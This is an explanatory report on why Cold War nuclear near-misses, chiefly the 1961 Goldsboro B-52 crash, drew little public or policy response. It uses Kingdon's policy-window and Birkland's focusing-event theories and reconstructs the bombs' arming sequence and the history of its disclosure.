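# Nuclear near-misses that never became focusing events

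## What makes an event open a policy window, and can a near-miss do it?

A nuclear near-miss is an event that could have led to a nuclear explosion or nuclear war but did not. Several occurred during the Cold War. A bomber broke up in flight and two hydrogen bombs fell on farmland in North Carolina. American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms of missile attacks. A NATO exercise may have looked to Moscow like cover for a real strike. Historians still disagree about how close each came to disaster. These events mostly led to little public debate and few new policies that a voter could have noticed.

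Other alarming events have led legislatures to act. *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) recounts how the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. To explain why one event changes policy and another fades, political scientists rely largely on two concepts, the policy window and the focusing event.

### Kingdon's three streams

Both terms come from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists inside and outside government draft and revise whether or not anyone in power wants them. The politics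 stream contains the party balance, interest-group pressure and the national mood, meaning officials' sense of what the public wants.

A policy window is a short period in which people recognise a problem, a workable solution is available, and politicians have both a motive and a chance to adopt it. Attention tends to move on before anyone can draft a remedy from scratch, so the remedy usually has to exist beforehand. Many windows close with nothing done. Someone also has to connect the solution to the problem and win political support for it. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, gives this role to policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, energy and resources in showing that their preferred solution fits a problem already under discussion.

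Officials learn of some problems through indicators, such as a rising unemployment rate, and of others through feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these problems often need a push, which he called a focusing event. He used the term loosely to cover disasters, the sudden spread of a powerful symbol (such as the CAT scanner as an emblem of rising medical costs) and even a policy maker's personal experience.

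### Birkland's definition and its conditions

Thomas Birkland kept only the disaster-like meaning and defined it precisely enough to study. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, quotes his 1997 definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It is harmful or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or community of interest. It is also "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously".

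A researcher can check each of these conditions separately. DeLeo and colleagues did so for COVID-19, which commentators had widely labelled a focusing event:

| Condition | Question to ask of an event | COVID-19, as DeLeo and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Did it arrive with little or no warning? | No: cases grew over weeks |
| Relatively rare | Does it fall outside the normal run of events? | Yes |
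| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Did it do damage, or show that damage could come? | Yes, both |
| Concentrated | Does the harm fall on a particular place or group? | No: global |
| Known to all almost at once | Did the public learn of it when officials did? | No: officials knew first |

COVID-19 did not meet three of the five conditions, yet it dominated the agenda. The researchers counted entries in the Congressional Record and stories in the New York Times from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 had a larger estimated effect on both than SARS, Ebola, avian influenza or swine influenza. They had only nine months of pandemic data and warned readers to treat the estimates with caution, but it is hard to doubt that COVID-19 had the larger effect. So the conditions describe a typical focusing event, but an event can draw public attention without meeting all of them.

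American health officials knew of the COVID-19 virus at least a week before the general public did, and the delay did not keep the issue off the agenda. A gap between official and public knowledge therefore does not by itself prevent an event from becoming a focusing event, though the COVID-19 case does not test a gap of decades. But the pandemic's enormous visible harm made up for the conditions it did not meet, and a near-miss causes no such harm.

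Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. Birkland (2019) called the theory "entirely retrodictive" in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper he marked as work in progress. Researchers find out how focal an event was by watching its effects, which Birkland's own work looked for in the two years after the event. If the public hears about an event much later, that two-year period could start at the event or at the disclosure, and the choice may change how focal the event appears.

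### Does a near-miss qualify?

Under the 1997 wording, a near-miss can open a policy window, because an event that only reveals possible harm meets the condition on harm. A bomb that almost explodes reveals a good deal of possible harm. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare similarly describe an event that "is or is potentially harmful". Kingdon also allowed that a disaster can serve as a warning of something worse to come.

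The research behind the definition fits near-misses less well than the definition itself does. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and he measured the size of an event by factors such as the number of deaths and the value of destroyed property. A near-miss can score zero on both. At the end of his 2019 paper, Birkland recommends keeping the term "focusing event" for a "sudden, harmful, unexpected event". Read literally, this would exclude near-misses, but earlier in the paper he repeats that suggested harm is enough. I take the short version as shorthand for the long one, as a student of the theory naturally would, but few applications of the theory test the point.

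The closest case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, and the public heard about it promptly. By Birkland's account, the accident did no visible damage and killed no one, which left its meaning open to interpretation. Supporters of nuclear power went to Congress more readily than oil companies did after the Exxon Valdez spill, and they presented the accident as a success because the plant's redundant safety systems had worked. The spill could not be presented that way because it left oiled seabirds on Alaskan beaches. Birkland's 1997 book credits Three Mile Island with less concrete results than the spill, partly because its effects were intangible and partly because nuclear politics had already polarised.

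Three Mile Island may not have caused even the results that people credit to it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, dated the collapse of the old promotional regime for civilian nuclear power to 1974, five years before the accident. One case cannot settle whether a near-miss can open a policy window, but this one shows that an event with almost no visible harm can get attention. It also shows the particular weakness of such events, which is that the same facts support both "we were lucky" and "the safeguards worked". The people who run the safeguards have good reason to prefer the second explanation.

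### What has to happen afterwards

An event does not write a law. Kingdon said that focusing events need accompaniments, and later research has filled in what these are.

Organised groups are one factor in whether an event opens a policy window. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to widen or contain an issue after an event, and that the outcome varies with the type of event and with who already works in the field. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil industry representatives testified less and spoke of oil spills in general. Groups can only compete over an event in this way if somebody outside the responsible organisation knows about it.

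A ready solution matters as much. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but its supporters had wanted most of its provisions for years. The aviation-security measures that followed were also mostly old proposals. The attacks gave advocates an occasion to bundle these proposals together.

Framing then determines which problem people think the event revealed. Birkland once assumed that a focusing event would narrow the argument about causes. By 2019 he thought this was at best incomplete, because people had blamed the 1999 Columbine school shooting on everything from the availability of guns to video games to lax parenting. Congress responded with tougher penalties and money for school security, more because it had the power to legislate on those than because of any analysis of the shooting.

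Single shocks may also matter less than is often assumed. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, who found that one-off events tend not to open windows, which open instead as experience of a problem accumulates. Kingdon noticed something similar in his interviews. His transport experts mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year. A crash that might be dismissed as a fluke can look like part of a trend when another follows soon after. Near-misses might open a window in the same way, since they ought to be more frequent than disasters, but only if the public hears about each one.

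The time for action is limited. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a domestic problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so briefly, and fades while still largely unresolved. In the pre-problem stage, the condition exists and experts may know of it, but the public does not. Alarmed discovery follows, then a growing sense of what a remedy would cost, then a decline of interest, and finally a stage in which the issue gets only occasional attention. Opponents of change can often wait for interest to fade. Governments seem to act when the public is paying attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it.

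Public attention to disasters may vary from one decade to another. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, whose abstract appeared in May 2026, compared Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found that interest fell significantly and stayed down. Eighteen storms is a small sample, and searches measure curiosity, not what a legislature takes up. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an event of a given size will draw the same response in every period.

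### Agenda change, policy change and learning

When people say that an event "changed nothing", they may mean that it didn't change the agenda or that it didn't change policy. The agenda changes when government starts to consider possible action on the problem, and policy changes when government adopts a measure. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats these as separate phases, each with its own ways to fail. School shootings, for example, regularly take over the American agenda without producing much policy.

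Learning, by contrast, occurs when officials use new information to understand why the event happened and how to prevent another. Instrumental learning is about whether a rule, device or procedure works. Social learning is about how people define the problem and what they think causes it. A new law does not prove that either kind of learning occurred. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven American statutes on COVID-19 from March to August 2020, nearly all of which supplied relief money or loosened existing programmes. They identify one real case of instrumental learning, in which Congress adjusted a small-business loan scheme after businesses that used it complained.

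Change can also happen without a policy window, which is important for military organisations. An agency can replace a faulty switch or rewrite a procedure without the issue reaching the public agenda, and without legislation or the involvement of outside groups. Looking only at headlines and statutes will miss this kind of change. But an agency is unlikely to reconsider on its own whether it should be running the dangerous operation at all.

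### Three kinds of nuclear near-miss

The four cases in this history are a weapon accident, two cases of false warning, and an exercise that may have been misread. The accident happened in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The first false-warning case covers November 1979 and June 1980, when computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America, falsely indicated Soviet attacks. In the second, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Soviet leaders may have misread Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, but how seriously they took it remains in dispute. After describing the cases,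 this report considers whether secrecy, delay or the lack of harm best explains the weak public response.

The core, or pit, of a nuclear weapon contains the fissile material in which the explosive chain reaction starts. Crews carrying early American bombs kept the core separate and inserted it only when they might have to use the weapon, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive without causing a nuclear explosion. In the later 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, which are quicker to use because the core is always inside. Their safety depends on their design and on a series of devices that keep the firing circuits from working, including the arm/safe switch, which must be set to "arm" before those circuits can work.

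Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. Its planners feared that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers on the ground, so SAC kept some ready to take off within minutes and, until 1968, kept others in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. This last practice, called airborne alert, protected the bombers but exposed their weapons to the ordinary hazards of flying.

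Warning came from two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles later, once they rise above the horizon. The sensors work on different physical principles, so there is reason to doubt a report from one that the other does not confirm. American officers could convene three levels of emergency call about a possible attack, and the middle one, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers.

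A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes or less. Detection, assessment and telephone calls use up part of that time, so a president who wanted to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them would have had only a few minutes to decide.

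## How close did the Goldsboro bombs come to a nuclear explosion in 1961?

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52G from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina was flying an airborne alert mission over the Atlantic, carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. During refuelling, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off excess fuel, but the leak became a rupture and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel within two or three minutes. The pilot turned back to land. At roughly 10,000 feet he lost control, apparently because part of the wing had come off, and he ordered the crew out. Five of the eight men survived. The aircraft broke up over farmland near Goldsboro, and both bombs fell out.

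Both bombs were sealed-pit weapons, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. By that evening a team had arrived from the Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories. It included H. D. Bickelman of the Sandia Corporation, whose engineers worked on the bombs' safety devices. In *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, Bickelman (1961) recorded whether each recovered component had operated.

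### How a Mark 39 was meant to fire

Before a deliberate drop, the crew had to do two things. They pulled a lanyard to remove the safing pins, which held the bomb's arming rods in place. They also operated two separate cockpit controls, which together sent a 28-volt signal to the arm/safe switch inside the bomb and turned it from "safe" to "arm". The rest was automatic:

1. As the bomb leaves its rack, the arming rods pull out and trip a small generator, which gives a single pulse of electricity.
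2. The pulse starts a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer.
3. A pressure switch closes once the bomb has fallen far enough. Current from the low-voltage battery now reaches the arm/safe switch. If that switch is on "arm", the current goes through and connects the firing circuit to a second, high-voltage battery.
4. When the timer runs out, it starts the high-voltage battery, which charges the firing circuit.
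5. The impact crushes a sensor in the nose, and the firing circuit discharges into the detonators.

Most of these steps depend only on the bomb falling. Weaver pointed out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a 2014 Sandia paper, that devices like pressure sensors are difficult to use as safeguards because they respond the same way to an accidental drop as to an intended one. The pins and the arm/safe switch were the parts that depended on a human decision.

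### Weapon 1: the bomb with the parachute

The bomb that investigators called Weapon 1 left the rear bomb bay at about 9,000 feet. The forces of the aircraft's break-up pulled its lanyard without any action by the crew. The safing pin holes were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as if a crewman had removed them. The arming rods then came out and the generator fired.

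From there the sequence ran almost to its end. The low-voltage battery came on, the parachute opened, and the pressure switch closed all its contacts. The parachute slowed the fall enough for the timer to complete its 42 seconds and start the high-voltage battery. The impact with sandy soil crushed the nose sensor, which would have set off the weapon in a combat drop.

A disposal team found one bomb standing upright, with its nose eighteen inches into the ground and its parachute hanging in the trees. Its arm/safe switch was still on "safe" and had passed no current, so the firing circuit had never connected to the high-voltage battery and held no charge.

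### Weapon 2: the bomb that read "arm"

Weapon 2 fell from the forward bay, apparently still attached to its rack, and came free of it only a few thousand feet above the ground. Its pins and rods had also come out, and its low-voltage battery and timer had started. The parachute did not open, for reasons nobody established. The bomb hit the ground at high speed after 12 to 15 seconds, with the timer less than halfway through its run, so the high-voltage battery never started. For the timer to finish during a free fall, a crew would have had to release the bomb from about 35,000 feet.

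The impact left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across. People at the site first assumed the conventional explosive had gone off, but when the diggers reached the components, they found that it had not. The bomb's second stage, which contained uranium, is still in the ground.

After several days of digging through mud, the disposal team found the arm/safe switch. Jack ReVelle, one of the officers, recalled in 2013 that his sergeant called out that it was on "arm". Engineers at Sandia took the switch apart and found that the shock of landing had turned the indicator drum to "arm" but had also torn the switch's rotating wafers away from their contacts. Bickelman reported that all indications were that the contacts had never moved to the armed position.

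| Component | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
| Generator and low-voltage battery | Operated | Operated |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Ran 12–15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Operated | Did not operate |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Indicator on "arm", contacts broken |
| Firing circuit | No charge | No charge |

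Weapon 1, which landed gently and nearly intact, was much more dangerous than Weapon 2. It would have exploded with its full yield if its arm/safe switch had been on "arm". Nothing more would have happened with Weapon 2 even if its switch had been on "arm" and working, because its firing circuit had no high voltage.

### Why popular accounts confuse the two bombs

Specialists now agree on this ranking. In a 2000 reply to an inquiry, which appears in *Brush with Catastrophe?*, the weapons historian Chuck Hansen wrote that the parachute bomb came closest to firing. Weaver gives the same account. Bickelman did not rank the bombs, but he named one device that kept Weapon 1 from exploding and several things that stopped Weapon 2.

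It is easy to confuse which bomb came closer to exploding, because the switch that visibly read "arm" came from the one that could not have gone off. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, had a headline describing a multi-megaton bomb as "virtually 'armed'" when it crashed. Its editor, a specialist, had taken a 1961 Sandia report to mean that Weapon 2 was the closer call. Eric Schlosser, author of the nuclear-safety history *Command and Control*, wrote to him, and two days after publication he corrected the text to name Weapon 1, but the headline stayed the same.

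By then the uncorrected version had spread. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) keeps the original wording, in which the bomb "could have detonated" if the shock had not damaged the switch contacts. That is wrong, because there would have been no high-voltage current for intact contacts to carry. CNN's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated in North Carolina* (2014) quoted the headline, which was about Weapon 2, and followed it with a remark by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara as if both made the same point. McNamara's remark makes sense only for Weapon 1.

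Other errors come from inside the weapons establishment. In a classified 1987 Sandia review, quoted at length in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), R. N. Brodie wrote that the conventional explosive in Weapon 2 detonated on impact. That was the first guess at the crater, but the excavation had disproved it in 1961. Separately, the National Security Archive misidentifies the switch that kept Weapon 1 from detonating as the T-249, which was the control in the aircraft. The switch in the bomb was the MC-772.

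The Goldsboro bombs most likely contained their nuclear cores, without which no nuclear explosion is possible. Only earlier versions of the Mark 39 had removable cores, and a note in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* describes the Goldsboro weapons as most likely sealed-pit models, whose cores were built in. An entry on the same page mistakenly treats both weapons as the earlier type, with the removable core, or "nuclear capsule", missing. Wellerstein found readers making a similar mistake in 2013. They had confused Goldsboro with a bomb that the Air Force lost off Georgia in 1958, which may indeed have had no core.

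He also answers a more technical objection. The charges around an implosion bomb's core must all go off at the same instant for it to explode properly, so a fire or a blow is unlikely to cause a full nuclear explosion. This is often a good reason to doubt alarming stories about accidents, but it doesn't apply to Weapon 1 because that bomb was going through its own firing sequence, which was designed to set off the charges simultaneously.

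### Did the safeguards work?

Bickelman's summary concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally and that no hazard had resulted. He found that all of Sandia's components in Weapon 1 had performed as expected for a bomb that left the aircraft on "safe". He was correct about the arm/safe switch, which was meant to prevent an explosion if the bomb fell when nobody intended to use it, and did so.

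His colleagues J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland also concluded that February that the switches had operated as designed, but they were less comfortable with the safing pins, which should have kept the sequence from starting at all. The crew could remove the pins from the cockpit with a lanyard, and the aircraft's break-up had pulled them out the same way. The two engineers wrote that nobody could rely on such pins in this kind of accident, and they urged the rapid completion of a modification that would eliminate them. The modification dated from January 1960, but neither Goldsboro bomb had received it. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, had complained about the lanyards in a 1959 letter reproduced by the National Security Archive, though he also called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" in it.

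McNamara was much more alarmed. At a meeting of State and Defense officials in January 1963, he said that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion in two crashes, one in North Carolina and one in Texas. This famous phrase is weak technical evidence because it comes from a note-taker's summary and covers two different accidents. Wellerstein notes that McNamara was arguing at the time against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from the president, and a frightening example helped his case. Still, crossed wires are a fair description of what could have gone wrong, as a Sandia engineer explained six years later.

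Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a short classified memo in October 1969 to correct a popular account of the accident. The memo became public only in 2013. Jones found mistakes in the account, including an exaggerated yield, but thought its main point was right. By his count, three of the parachute bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to prevent the arming sequence, and the country had escaped disaster only because of "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He considered it credible that, in a mid-air break-up, a broken wire could touch the line that carried the arming signal and set the switch to "arm". The bomb could then have produced a nuclear explosion. He concluded that the Mark 39 Mod 2 was not safe enough for airborne alert.

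Jones did not contradict the engineers of 1961 on any fact about Weapon 1. They had established what the switch did in that crash, and he asked how far anyone should trust it in another. In an internal film that Wellerstein describes, Bill Stevens, another Sandia safety engineer, said that some people can say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one operated. Supporters and critics of nuclear power could read Three Mile Island in the same two ways. There is more evidence for judging between the two readings of Goldsboro, because engineers knew a good deal about how this sort of switch behaved.

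### How the same kind of switch behaved elsewhere

The arm/safe switch, also called the ready/safe switch, turned when it received 28 volts of direct current, which aircraft wiring normally carries. Weaver explains that loose or shorted wires in the aircraft or the weapon could apply that voltage to the switch, and that a crewman could arm a bomb by bumping the control or playing with it when bored. In his memo, Jones mentions several cases in which crews had flown weapons with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

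In the Sandia film, another engineer, Charlie Burks, gives a larger figure of thirty-odd incidents in which the switch had operated inadvertently. He considered it fortunate that the Goldsboro bombs did not have the same fault. Brodie wrote in his review that the wire to the switch might be tens of feet long, and he did not see how anyone could argue that a severe accident would never put 28 volts on it. He wrote that there would have been a nuclear detonation if the switch in Weapon 1 had operated by mistake before the aircraft broke up.

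On 14 March 1961, seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying two Mark 39s that already had the newer arm/safe switch. When set to "safe", this switch should also have kept the low-voltage battery from starting, but the battery in one bomb started anyway, probably because a shorted cable carried the generator's pulse around the switch. The accident shows that a crash could create electrical paths the designers had not intended. Jones had worried about a different fault, a short that would turn the switch to "arm", and the evidence from Yuba City does not show how likely that was.

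These incidents make Jones's short circuit a realistic possibility. How often it would happen can't be estimated from thirty-odd failures alone, because the rate also depends on how many switches were in service and for how long. Most of these failures presumably happened in routine handling or flight, where conditions are quite unlike those in a disintegrating aircraft.

### Why "three of four failed" is not a probability

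Jones's count has become the best-known fact about the accident. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, repeated it, and the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reported that a single switch had averted a blast. The number depends on what counts as a step. McNamara told reporters in the early 1980s that the mechanism had "six or seven steps" and had gone through all but one. Both versions suggest that the bomb completed most of the sequence leading to an explosion, which is true, but this doesn't show how likely an explosion was.

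Suppose a hypothetical bomb has four safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is one in 100 million. Now suppose that the break-up of an aircraft always defeats the first three together. The chance of an explosion in such a crash is then one in 100, a million times higher, although the bomb still has four safeguards. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff used reasoning similar to the first calculation, though without numbers, when they called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because setting off a weapon required "four separate control mechanisms".

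The remaining protection was the fourth safeguard, and the crash is weak evidence of how reliable it was. A robust switch might turn to "arm" in one break-up out of 10,000, and a fragile one in one out of 20. After a single crash with the other three safeguards gone, an investigator would find the robust switch still on "safe" 99.99 per cent of the time and the fragile one 95 per cent. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, finding the switch on "safe" should raise her confidence in the robust one only from 50 to about 51 per cent. The chance of the switch turning to "arm" in the next break-up could still be either one in 10,000 or one in 20, a 500-fold difference.

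There had been too few accidents to estimate the risk of a detonation reliably. When Sandia formed a safety department in the late 1960s, Weaver recounts, its engineers found they could not calculate meaningful odds from the weapons that had survived crashes and fires. Twenty-three weapons, for instance, had been directly in accidental fires, and none had detonated. If every fire carried the same risk, that record would establish only that the risk was below about 12 per cent per fire, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The Pentagon's standard from 1968 allowed no more than one chance in a million per accident.

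The steps that remained before a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro are known, but the probability of an explosion is not. One switch stopped Weapon 1, and switches of that kind had a record of operating when they should not. Stevens, who worked on these problems for some thirty years, wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", in a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022).

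## What did the public know about Goldsboro before 2013?

The public learned within hours that a bomber had crashed near Goldsboro with two hydrogen bombs aboard. From 1962, anyone could read in a book that one of the bombs had gone through nearly all the steps to an explosion, although the author got several details wrong. The public learned only in 2013 that a senior weapons-safety engineer had privately agreed with him. Popular accounts often treat the narrow escape as a secret that lasted half a century. Apple (2026), in *Broken Arrow*, a newspaper feature for the crash's 65th anniversary, says that declassified reports did not reveal the near-explosion until 2013. This is roughly right about the official reports, but the story itself was already public.

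### What the Air Force said in 1961

The Goldsboro News-Argus put the burning wreckage on its front page and followed the story until June. The Air Force immediately acknowledged both bombs. According to UNC Libraries' *This Month in North Carolina History*, officials stressed that the bombs were "unarmed", meaning safety devices were in place to prevent an explosion, and that there was no danger of radiation. Local papers reported that one bomb had come down by parachute and the other lay in the wreckage. The first reports described the second bomb as intact, according to *B-52 Bomber Crash Near Goldsboro*, a local history page based on the News-Argus. But it had smashed into the ground about 500 yards from the main wreckage, and most of it was buried.

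It was defensible to call the bombs "unarmed", because the crew had never set either one to "arm". Even Chuck Hansen, who thought the accident very dangerous, described them that way. But a reader could hardly have guessed from the word that batteries had started and a timer had run out.

People near the crash had some reason to doubt the reassurances. *Remembering the night two atomic bombs fell* (Newcott, 2021) reports that Billy Reeves, who was seventeen and lived a quarter of a mile away, remembered a helicopter overhead with a loudspeaker repeating the word "evacuate". Airmen with carbines roped off the area and warned onlookers of possible radioactivity. The Debrief's *A B-52 Carrying Two Hydrogen Bombs Broke Apart Over North Carolina* calls this warning the military's only admission of a nuclear danger for decades.

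The excavation caused more suspicion. On 26 January the Air Force asked people to return any aircraft parts they had picked up, without saying that it was also looking for bomb parts. Rumours spread that a weapon was missing and that the town might have to evacuate, and officials were denying them by late February. The Air Force then confirmed that it was searching for a missing portion of a nuclear weapon, which the News-Argus reported on 27 March. In May the paper described this as a "small inert portion", and in June, when the digging stopped, the Air Force emphasised that it had removed all the explosive components. None of these statements mentioned uranium, although the Pentagon's later summary of the accident did. A senator entered that summary in the Congressional Record in 1992, and ibiblio's *First Things First* (2000) reproduces it, but it does not describe how close either bomb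 came to firing.

A few people in Congress could have known much more than the public. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* lists among its sources a letter about the crash that Herbert Loper, a Defense Department official, wrote on the day of the crash to the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme. Loper wrote again two days later to correct his statement that the explosive in the second bomb had detonated. On 27 March, the day the News-Argus reported on the missing part, the Atomic Energy Commission sent the committee's executive director the analysis in which Sandia's engineers described the arming sequence and urged faster changes to the bombs. Policy makers and the public therefore learned of the crash at the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, but learned of the danger at different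 times.

It is less clear whether the Air Force was hiding a danger it recognised. Officials had a motive to keep quiet. A 1959 Sandia study that the National Security Archive later obtained warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could cause "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". But many of those who denied the danger probably believed what they said. In a review on his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein credits Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* with a simple explanation for why official accounts contradicted each other. The engineers responsible for safety worked at some distance from the Air Force, whose leaders thought the weapons were safe and dismissed civilian worries.

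### Ralph Lapp's account of 1962

Ralph Lapp, a nuclear physicist, seems to have published the first claim of a narrow escape in *Kill and Overkill* (1962). In a passage quoted in *Brush with Catastrophe?*, he wrote that each bomb had six interlocking safety mechanisms, which had to operate in sequence. He said the fall had set off five of them and "only a single switch" had prevented an explosion.

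This was the account that Parker Jones of Sandia set out to correct in his 1969 memo. Macdonald (2013), in *Inaccuracies*, a blog post on the newly released memo, goes through the corrections:

- Lapp had called the event an "incident", and Jones preferred "accident".
- Lapp had given the yield of each bomb as 24 megatons. Macdonald reports Jones's figure as 2.4, which is lower than the 3.8 that historians now use.
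- There were four safety mechanisms, not six, and one of the four had no effect in the air.
- The order in which they operated did not matter.

Jones also accused Lapp of relying on bad sources or misusing them for his own benefit. Then he wrote that "the central point is correctly stated".

Lapp overstated the yield by a large factor, which gave specialists who knew the correct figure an easy reason to distrust the rest of his account, while other writers copied his number. Hansen complained in 2000 that almost every popular account had misdescribed the bombs, most commonly as 24-megaton weapons. Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described Goldsboro as perhaps the most important published example of an accident that nearly became a catastrophe, but its judgement appears to rest on Lapp.

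### What former officials and historians added

Better support came from people who had worked in the Pentagon. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Mother Jones magazine in April 1981 that he had seen a classified document confirming Lapp's claim. Macdonald guesses that this was the Jones memo, but Ellsberg said he saw the document while at the Pentagon, which he left before Jones wrote the memo. Sandia's 1961 analysis is a better candidate, because Ellsberg argued that every kind of safeguard had failed on one bomb or the other, and he would have needed a document that covered both.

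Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense three days before the crash, then made his remark to reporters about the bomb's "six or seven steps". Most accounts date this to September 1983, though they cite a front-page newspaper story dated September 1981. Either way, he confirmed the main point about thirty years before the memo came out. He was a private citizen by then, and the government did not endorse what he said.

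In October 2000 Hansen sent a long technical description to *Broken Arrow*, an ibiblio website on the crash, which published it that autumn. He listed the components that had operated in each bomb and counted three of four arming devices as actuated on the one with the parachute. His sources included Sandia's 1961 analysis, with the bomb's name deleted from the title, so he had presumably worked from a censored copy. Anyone with an internet connection could therefore have learned nearly everything important about the near-explosion thirteen years before its supposed disclosure.

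Many North Carolinians knew little or nothing about the accident, even though magazines, newspapers and television had all covered it and residents interviewed for the website said the story was "no big secret". People who looked it up found conflicting accounts. A University of North Carolina academic, also interviewed for the website, doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident. Jessica Sedgwick's 2008 article for UNC Libraries included McNamara's statement but wrongly applied it to the bomb without a parachute.

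By 2011 the state had put up a roadside marker in the nearby town of Eureka with the words "Widespread disaster averted". The accompanying essay, the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Nuclear Mishap (F-70)* (2023), reports that seven of eight switches and devices failed. Lapp had said five of six, McNamara all but one of six or seven, and Hansen three of four. They agreed that one switch had prevented an explosion, but a reader comparing their figures could reasonably have wondered whether any of them had good information.

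### How the memo came out

Schlosser, a journalist best known for *Fast Food Nation*, spent six years on *Command and Control*. He searched archives, interviewed weapon designers and filed Freedom of Information Act requests. One request produced Jones's memo, titled "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". The Los Angeles Times reported that his requests also produced a count of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968.

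Schlosser gave the memo to the Guardian, which published it on 20–21 September 2013, shortly after his book appeared. News organisations in several countries reported it within a day or two, including Germany's Deutsche Welle in *Singularly assured destruction* (2013). Many presented it as a reversal of the official story. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* (2013) opened by saying that the documents countered a long-standing government narrative. A BBC report carried by Illinois Public Media was more exact, saying that the government had acknowledged the accident before but had never made public how close the bomb came to detonating.

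A librarian at the University of North Carolina asked on the UNC Libraries blog whether anyone else was surprised by the wide attention to the story. Apart from the "undeniable lure" of declassified documents, the librarian saw little that Sedgwick had not covered five years earlier. *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, a National Public Radio story carried by Connecticut Public, also called the Goldsboro story well known and reminded readers of McNamara's statement. Slate, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, wrote that the accident was "not news" but that people had long debated how close it came to disaster.

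The National Security Archive released Sandia's 1961 analysis the following June. The analysis was eight years older than Jones's memo, longer, and more technical, but it got less attention, and some of that attention went to the mistaken headline about the two bombs.

### What an official document added

The librarian was right that the basic claim was old, but somewhat unfair to the memo. A reader commenting on the librarian's post quoted the Guardian reporter's defence of the story. The reporter had written that the new element was the opinion of a leading expert on nuclear weapons safety, which contradicted the official position that lives had never been at risk.

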